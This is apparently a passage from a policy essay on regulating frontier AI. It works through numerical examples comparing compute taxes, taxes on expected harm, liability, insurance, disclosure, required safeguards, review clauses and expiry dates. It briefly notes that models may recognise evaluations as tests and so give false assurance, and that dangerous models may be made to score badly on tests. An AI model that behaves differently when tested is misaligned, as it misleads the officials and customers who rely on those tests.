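On 26 June the department let certain "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic added safeguards. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Most users had been without it for 19 days.

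Lawyers and reporters have described the losses from the order but have not estimated their monetary value. One customer, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued to overturn the order. The first organisations to regain Mythos 5 included some that defend critical infrastructure, so the order had kept a security tool from defenders as well as attackers for two weeks. Fable 5 also came back with limits. The risk-intelligence company RANE (2026) reported that some of its routine tasks, including coding, would go to an older model. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government had meanwhile asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

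Officials needed to weigh the benefits users lost against any reduction in risk. As a made-up example, if a million users each valued the lost models at $2 a day, 19 days without them would cost $38 million. The suspension would be worth that if it lowered the chance of a $400 million break-in by ten percentage points. It is unclear whether it did. Anthropic argued that the weaknesses were minor and that other companies' models shared them. If so, users who switched to those models during the suspension took the same risk.

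Outsiders cannot judge the order because the government did not publish it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls its breadth unprecedented and suggests that the department publish the threat it sees and the steps that would remove it. Anthropic, which had its own reason to stress the order's drawbacks, warned that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments" (LBC, 2026).

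Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, expect such orders to push foreign customers towards Chinese and open models, but they do not measure the effect. Testing this would require usage records showing what share of foreign customers left American models in June and had not returned months later. If customers had merely waited, usage would dip and then recover.

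### Moving the risk to another firm or country

Risk can move along a supply chain. Benjamin Laufer, Jon Kleinberg and Hoda Heidari (2025) modelled a company that builds a general AI model and another that adapts it for a particular use. Suppose that without regulation the builder would give its model six units of safety, because buyers want a reliable product. A law then requires the adapter to make sure the finished product has at least five. Because the adapter must now make up any shortfall, the builder supplies only three units, the adapter adds two, and safety falls from six to five. A stricter rule, or one that binds both companies, avoids this. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), which models competition between adapters more directly, does not find the effect, so the effect may be rarer than the first paper implies.

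Tests that models may recognise as tests can create false assurance. Officials and customers may drop other precautions once a model passes, and this mistake would show up as accidents involving models that had passed.

Developers may also move abroad, especially to escape a charge tied to a place, as Faivre and Cen warned. A rule attached to sales is harder to escape. For example, a company that wants European customers must follow the EU's AI Act wherever it trains its models. Threats to leave are weak evidence of what companies will do. OpenAI's chief executive suggested in 2023 that the company might leave the EU over the Act, but it still sells there.

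Moving AI development abroad could be worse than moving a steel mill, whose carbon emissions do the same damage anywhere. Developers working under looser rules abroad may build a more dangerous model than they would have built at home, and that model can still do harm in the home country.

Rivalry therefore changes which rule is best. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two developers that each choose how fast to advance while safety research moves at a fixed, slower pace. If the leader gets ahead of the safety research, both developers face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Fudenberg and Koh think the model may also apply to the United States and China.

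Suppose two developers' profits each grow 10% a year if both race and 5% a year if both keep to the pace of safety research, and each developer discounts future profits at 15% a year. Keeping pace is worth 1 / (0.15 − 0.05), or 10 times this year's profit. If racing brings a constant yearly risk of disaster *h*, it is worth 1 / (0.15 − 0.10 + *h*). That is about 14 times this year's profit if *h* is 2%, and less than 7 times if *h* is 10%. Racing and keeping pace are worth the same when *h* is 5%.

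Even above that level, one developer might gain by running ahead while the other holds back. Fudenberg and Koh show that when the danger is low, the only stable outcome is a race, and when it is high, both developers hold back. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome is stable, and each developer's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

A few things follow for regulators:

- The risk depends on whoever is ahead. Slowing the follower does nothing to reduce it, and slowing the leader helps only until the follower catches up. ChinaTalk's estimate puts that gap at six to seven months for Chinese laboratories.
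- The developers in the model count only their own lost profits. If a charge made them count other people's losses too, they would be more willing to hold back.
- Holding back is harder to sustain when a developer can hide its progress, because it can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. Disclosure of what models can do inside a company makes a common limit easier to keep.

A country may do best to pause even if its rival won't. In the model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), this happens once the risk of catastrophe passes a threshold. Suppose catastrophe would cost a country 100 and losing the race would cost it 20. If it pauses while its rival races, it loses the race and faces a 10% chance of catastrophe, for an expected cost of 10 + 0.9 × 20 = 28. If both race, it has an even chance of winning, so the race costs it 10 on average, but the chance of catastrophe is higher.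 If that chance is 15%, racing has an expected cost of 15 + 0.85 × 10 = 23.5, so the country should race. Above 20%, it should pause. A government that put a higher cost on losing the race would have a higher threshold, so two governments that agreed about the danger could still choose differently.

Abiri rejects what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the idea that a country with safety rules will lose the AI race. He argues that it depends on three mistaken assumptions: that a lead lasts, that rules slow innovation much, and that a lead makes a country safer. His best evidence against the first is that the measured gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months, so a lead gained by dropping safety rules might soon disappear. Against the second, he cites companies that report that clear governance rules streamline their work. Against the third, he argues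 that deregulation leaves a country more exposed to cyberattacks and biological weapons.

But if abilities spread that fast, one country's rules cannot keep a dangerous ability out of the world for long. Abiri's reply is strongest for harms that a country can prevent at home. A law that makes developers seal their test environments protects American companies from American agents, whatever China does. The reply is weaker for a worldwide catastrophe, where the benefit of one country's restraint depends on whether others follow. Officials could check for relocation by recording where developers train models and employ researchers. If training and research jobs move abroad while sales at home hold steady, the rule has probably moved the work without reducing the country's exposure to the models.

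### Side effects that help

A fair count of side effects includes the benefits. Jarvis and colleagues estimated that Germany's nuclear phase-out caused deaths from local air pollution valued at $8.7 billion a year, or about $240 for each extra tonne of carbon dioxide. A policy that cut the same coal burning would have avoided those deaths, a benefit almost five times the $50 a tonne they assigned to the climate damage. With their lower estimate of the deaths, the health benefit would still be more than twice the climate benefit. A regulator that counted only the climate damage would set too low a price on coal.

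Rules on AI could have similar benefits. Some of the controls that keep agents inside a test environment also make it harder for thieves to reach the model's weights. If this benefit is real, developers that tightened those controls should suffer fewer successful intrusions. When a developer publishes an account of an accident, rivals can fix the same flaw before it hurts anyone, so there should be fewer repeats of an accident after the first report. A rise in reported accidents just after a disclosure rule begins is harder to interpret, because it may mean only that companies have stopped hiding them.

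## Comparing the instruments on one model release

The instruments are easiest to compare when they all act on the same decision. Suppose a developer is about to release a powerful new model. Every number in this example is an assumption:

- The release earns the developer $10 billion and gives users benefits worth $6 billion beyond what they pay.
- It has a 2% chance of doing $1 trillion of harm to other people, an expected harm of $20 billion.
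- Safeguards would cut that chance to 0.4%, and the expected harm to $4 billion.
- The safeguards cost the developer $2 billion, made up of $0.5 billion for the work and $1.5 billion in profit lost to delay. Users lose $1 billion by waiting.

| Choice | Developer | Users | Expected harm to others | Everyone together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No release | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Release without safeguards | $10bn | $6bn | $20bn | −$4bn |
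| Release with safeguards | $8bn | $5bn | $4bn | $9bn |

The developer loses nothing in the accident unless someone makes it pay. Otherwise, it releases the model without safeguards because it earns $10 billion that way, compared with $8 billion if it uses them. Using safeguards would make society as a whole, including the developer, $13 billion better off.

An instrument that charges the developer will lead to a protected release only if it makes an unprotected release cost the developer over $2 billion more than a protected one. It must also take less than $8 billion from the protected release, or the developer will cancel the release.

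### Taxes and permits

A flat tax on training compute fails the first condition at any rate, because the developer uses the same computing power with or without safeguards. At $5 billion, it keeps $5 billion from an unprotected release and $3 billion from a protected one, so it skips the safeguards. At $12 billion, it would lose money either way and doesn't release the model. That is $4 billion better for society than an unprotected release, but it gives up the $9 billion that a protected one would bring. (The tax itself doesn't change the total, since the government gains what the developer pays.)

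Tradable permits for computing power have the same flaw, unless the number of permits a developer needs depends on its safeguards, as Christoph proposes. The evaluators' multipliers would not have to match the true risks exactly, as long as the cost of the permits met the two conditions above.

A tax on expected harm charges $20 billion for an unprotected release and $4 billion for a protected one. The developer would lose $10 billion on the first and keep $4 billion from the second, so it uses the safeguards. Officials don't need an exact estimate of the risk to get this result. If they know that safeguards remove four-fifths of the risk, the developer will use them as long as officials put the chance of disaster without safeguards between 0.25% and 4%. Below that range, the developer would rather pay the tax than buy the safeguards, and above it, the developer cancels the release. Informed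 estimates of the risk of extinction from AI differ by more than the factor of 16 that this range covers.

The tax can still block a worthwhile release because it ignores the gain to users. If safeguards only halved the risk, a protected release would do $10 billion of expected harm and still bring society a net gain of $3 billion. The developer would cancel it, because it would owe $10 billion in tax and earn only $8 billion. Officials could avoid this by subtracting an estimate of the users' gain from the tax.

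### Liability, insurance and disclosure

Suppose the developer must pay for any harm it does, but has only $100 billion. Its expected payment is $2 billion without safeguards and $0.4 billion with them. The safeguards reduce its expected payment by $1.6 billion but cost $2 billion, so it doesn't adopt them.

Liability would work if the developer could pay the full $1 trillion and judged the risk correctly, because its expected payments would then be the same as under the tax on expected harm. But a developer that believed the chances were a tenth of their true size would expect to pay $2 billion without safeguards and $0.4 billion with them, the same as the developer with too little money.

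These weaknesses multiply. Let *a* be the share of the harm that a developer could pay for, *b* the share of the true risk that it believes in, and *s* the chance that someone sues and wins. It takes a precaution when

*a* × *b* × *s* × *H* > *c*

where *H* is the expected harm the precaution prevents and *c* is what it costs the developer. Here *H* is $16 billion and *c* is $2 billion, so the three fractions multiplied together must exceed one-eighth. A developer that could pay for half the harm, believed in half the risk and expected to be sued half the time would be exactly at the borderline.

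Compulsory insurance replaces the developer's estimate of the risk with the insurer's. Suppose the law caps the developer's liability at the insured amount, and the insurer checks the safeguards and charges a premium equal to the expected loss. The safeguards then lower the premium by $1.6 billion for each $100 billion of cover, so they pay for themselves only if the cover exceeds $125 billion.

If the developer's own $100 billion also stays at stake, it needs only slightly more than $25 billion of cover, provided it judges the risk correctly. If it thought the risk was a tenth of its true size, it would need about $115 billion, because it would underestimate its own expected loss but still have to pay the full premium. By the broker's estimate quoted earlier, insurers could absorb far less than any of these amounts from a single company.

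A duty to publish the risk assessment does not change the developer's choice between $10 billion and $8 billion unless someone acts on the assessment. Customers could change that choice by taking more than a fifth of their business elsewhere, but they have little reason to, because the harm falls on other people. A regulator, court or insurer is more likely to use the information.

### Required safeguards

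If the law requires the safeguards, the developer can earn $8 billion with them or nothing without them, so it uses them. But this depends on the penalty. If officials would catch violations half the time, the developer will comply only if the fine exceeds $4 billion. The U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would fine developers at least $1 million a day for releasing an advanced model without taking part in federal testing. At that minimum, the fine would take more than five years to reach $2 billion. Prior approval avoids this problem if officials can stop the release, but waiting for a decision adds costs. If the wait cost the developer and users another $2.5 billion, the total gain to society would fall from $9 billion to $6.5 billion.

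| Instrument | Developer expects to keep, without safeguards | Developer expects to keep, with safeguards | What it does | Value to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10bn | $8bn | Releases without safeguards | −$4bn |
| Compute tax of $5bn | $5bn | $3bn | Releases without safeguards | −$4bn |
| Compute tax of $12bn | −$2bn | −$4bn | Does not release | 0 |
| Tax on expected harm | −$10bn | $4bn | Releases with safeguards | $9bn |
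| Liability, $100bn of assets | $8bn | $7.6bn | Releases without safeguards | −$4bn |
| Unlimited liability, correct beliefs | −$10bn | $4bn | Releases with safeguards | $9bn |
| Unlimited liability, risk believed ten times smaller | $8bn | $7.6bn | Releases without safeguards | −$4bn |
| Insurance of $150bn, which is also the limit on liability | $7bn | $7.4bn | Releases with safeguards | $9bn |
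| Disclosure alone | $10bn | $8bn | Releases without safeguards | −$4bn |
| Required safeguards, fully enforced | Not allowed | $8bn | Releases with safeguards | $9bn |

Three charges match the required safeguards in the table, but a rule gives the developer no reason to go beyond it. Suppose a new precaution costs $0.5 billion and halves the remaining risk, preventing $2 billion of expected harm. A developer that only has to follow the rule would not take the precaution. Adding liability wouldn't help much, because a developer with $100 billion would save only $0.2 billion by taking it. A tax on the remaining expected harm would save the developer the full $2 billion, so a rule combined with that tax does better than the rule alone.

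The SAFE AI Act would instead add liability to its safety standards. The liability would matter mainly for harms a developer can pay for, such as break-ins.

### When the rule also covers harmless models

A regulator may be unable to tell the dangerous model from others like it. Suppose the rule also covers nine harmless models, each worth $1 billion to its developer and users together, and that complying costs $0.3 billion a model. Four developers expect to earn less than $0.3 billion, because most of the benefit goes to users, so they withdraw their models. The other five comply. The loss is 4 × $1 billion + 5 × $0.3 billion = $5.5 billion, which cuts the rule's net gain from $13 billion to $7.5 billion.

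How large must the risk be for this blunt rule to be worth having? Let *r* be the chance of disaster without safeguards, and suppose that safeguards still remove four-fifths of it. The rule prevents 0.8 × *r* × $1 trillion of expected harm. It costs $3 billion for the dangerous model and $5.5 billion for the harmless ones. The two sides are equal when

*r* = 8.5 / 800 ≈ 1.06%

If the rule did not also cover harmless models, it would be worth having at any risk above 0.375%. Covering them nearly triples the risk needed to justify the rule.

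The flat compute tax does worse on this test. If the harmless models use as much computing power as the dangerous one, a $12 billion tax stops all ten. Society avoids the $4 billion loss but gives up $9 billion, so it would be better off without the tax. Liability and a tax on expected harm cost the harmless models little, as long as courts and officials can recognise them as harmless.

Officials can make the rule less blunt by testing models first and requiring safeguards only for those that show dangerous abilities. If a test cost $50 million a model, or $0.5 billion for all ten, and always worked, the net gain would rise to $12.5 billion. Testing would still beat the blunt rule if it missed the dangerous model up to 38% of the time. But a developer has a reason to make a dangerous model do badly on the test, so officials would need to measure how often the test misses such models.

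### An order of questions

The example suggests an order in which to consider the instruments, starting with the ones that require the least knowledge from officials.

1. **Would the developer take the precaution anyway?** It will if the precaution saves it more than it costs. A rule would then mostly add paperwork.
2. **Is the precaution worth its full cost?** The count should include users' losses from delay. If the precaution fails, officials should look for a cheaper one before they consider stopping the activity.
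3. **Would liability be enough?** Officials can estimate the three fractions in the formula above. If the product is too small because the developer has too little money, compulsory insurance may help. If victims cannot find out who harmed them, a duty to report accidents may help.
4. **Can officials name a precaution that works, and check that developers use it?** If so, they can require it.
5. **Can they estimate the expected harm with and without precautions?** If so, they can tax it, which also rewards precautions that nobody has thought of yet.
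6. **If they can do neither, is no release better than an unprotected one?** A limited trial followed by approval may reveal enough to answer the earlier questions. It suits risks that a small trial can reveal without causing the disaster.
7. **Which harmless products would the rule reach?** If the losses are large, officials can narrow the rule or test first.

Officials may need different instruments for different harms from the same developer. Liability could be enough in the earlier hacking test, because a developer that could pay for the damage and judged the risk correctly would buy good sealing even if it expected to be sued for only one accident in four. For the $1 trillion disaster, officials also have to work through the later questions.

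### What to collect after a rule begins

Some of the estimates behind these answers will prove wrong, so a government should decide in advance what evidence would change its mind. For the blunt rule, it can calculate how far each assumption could change, with the others held fixed, before the rule would do more harm than good.

| Assumption | In the example | Rule stops being worth it | Evidence to collect |
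|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of disaster without safeguards | 2% | Below 1.06% | Accidents and near misses, including those in internal tests |
| Share of the risk that safeguards remove | 80% | Below 42.5% | Outside tests with safeguards on and off |
| Cost of delay to developer and users | $2.5bn | Above $10bn | Dates when models were ready, release dates and later sales |
| Harmless models withdrawn | 4 of 9 | Never, since losing all nine costs $9bn | Cancelled and postponed releases |

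Some of this evidence already exists inside companies. A regulator could ask Anthropic, for example, what it cost to put off pretraining its next model, and outside auditors could check such figures. Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028, and Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

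The EU's AI Act lists some of the data its reviewers must consider. By August 2028, and every four years after, the Commission must report on national authorities' money and staff, the fines they have imposed, the standards available, and how many firms have entered the market, including how many are small. The review clause, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 112*, also requires a full report on the Act by August 2029 and an assessment of its enforcement by August 2031. The list omits products that firms withdraw or postpone, which made up most of the losses from harmless models in the example. The Commission could still count them, but firms would have to tell it about products that never went on sale.

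The clause also requires a yearly review of which uses of AI the Act bans or treats as high-risk. The first, the European Commission's *Report Adopted Pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), came out in May 2026. The Commission examined 3,791 incidents from a database that the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, compiles mainly from press coverage. Nearly half fell outside the Act or under other EU laws, and about 30% deserved closer study. The database's summaries were often too short to classify an incident with confidence. Most governments that took part thought it was too early to change the lists, because enforcement had not begun. One suggested banning AI systems intended to develop or spread malware, but the Commission thought existing laws covered the danger well enough and put the idea on its monitoring list.

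The Commission did find that the Act had not banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, or images of child sexual abuse. A ban on both has applied since 2 December 2026, according to the amending law in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Commission had proposed that law in November 2025, mainly to postpone other duties, so the review may not have prompted the ban. But the case shows that lawmakers can close a gap quickly when an amending bill is already before them.

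*Regulatory Trial and Error*, an article in The Regulatory Review (2019), recommends that agencies do more than collect data. They should first ask whether a rule is necessary, and can then design it so that officials can easily test its effects and adjust it. For example, a regulator could require half of the developers to adopt a safeguard a year before the rest, then compare the two groups' accidents and delays. The comparison would be weak for frontier developers because there are only a few, but it could work for the thousands of firms that build products on their models.

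### Updating thresholds

A threshold needs a separate review because technology can make it obsolete while the rest of the law still works. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* cites a rule of thumb that algorithms become twice as efficient every 16 months. At that rate, California would have to lower its threshold of 10²⁶ operations by about 40% a year to keep covering models of the same ability.

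The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after, whether to change the definitions that decide which models and developers the law covers. The department must prefer definitions that are simple, that let developers know before training whether they are covered, and that outsiders can verify. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* lists no end date for these recommendations.

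Those criteria favour training compute, which a developer can plan in advance, over tested capability, which it learns only later. They may therefore lead the department to recommend a lower compute threshold instead of a better base. The department can only recommend changes, so the threshold will not change until lawmakers act.

New York has a similar arrangement. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, explains that from January 2028 the state's new AI office must report on safety incidents and may recommend changes to the law. The office must combine the incidents and remove companies' names. With so few frontier developers, it may have to leave out many details to keep readers from guessing the company. It may also receive few reports, because most reportable incidents involve death or injury.

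The European Commission can amend the threshold without a new law as algorithms and hardware improve (Future of Life Institute, 2024). Either the European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, can block a change within three months. Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, a new definition would take effect only if both houses of Congress approved it and it became law. The EU's approach is quicker, but the bill would make it harder for officials to expand their own powers.

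### Expiry dates

An expiry date forces lawmakers to decide whether to keep a rule. The testing programme in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Officials running the programme would have to propose a permanent system within 360 days and update the proposal every year, so Congress would have evidence when deciding on renewal.

The danger of an expiry date is that lawmakers do nothing and the rule lapses even if it is worth keeping. Suppose one dangerous model and nine harmless ones come out each year. At the assumed risk of 2%, the blunt rule is worth $7.5 billion a year. If the true risk is 0.5%, the rule costs society $4.5 billion a year. If one of these two estimates is right, letting the rule lapse is better only if there is less than a 37.5% chance that it is the 2% one. An expiry date makes most sense when officials already doubt the rule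 or lawmakers are likely to review the evidence before it expires.

A power can also continue by default. The Commission's power to change the compute threshold lasts for five years from August 2024, then renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council objects. The Commission must report on its use of the power at least nine months before the period ends, which gives the Parliament and the Council time to consider the report.

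Limits on other governments can also have expiry dates. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft by Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte that would override state AI laws for three years. States would then regain their powers unless Congress passed another law, so companies that wanted a single national rule would have a reason to support a permanent one.

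A government can set an expiry date on a company's permission to operate instead of on the rule. Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, has outlined a law that would require AI companies to hold charters, as national banks do, and to seek reapproval every ten years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). The company would have to act, by justifying itself again. But Congress would have to approve any company worth $1 billion or more, so a deadlock there could threaten a careful developer as easily as a careless one. Ten years is also a long time in AI. If algorithms kept doubling in efficiency every 16 months, a developer could train an equally capable model at the end of its charter with about 1/180 of the computing power it needed at the start.
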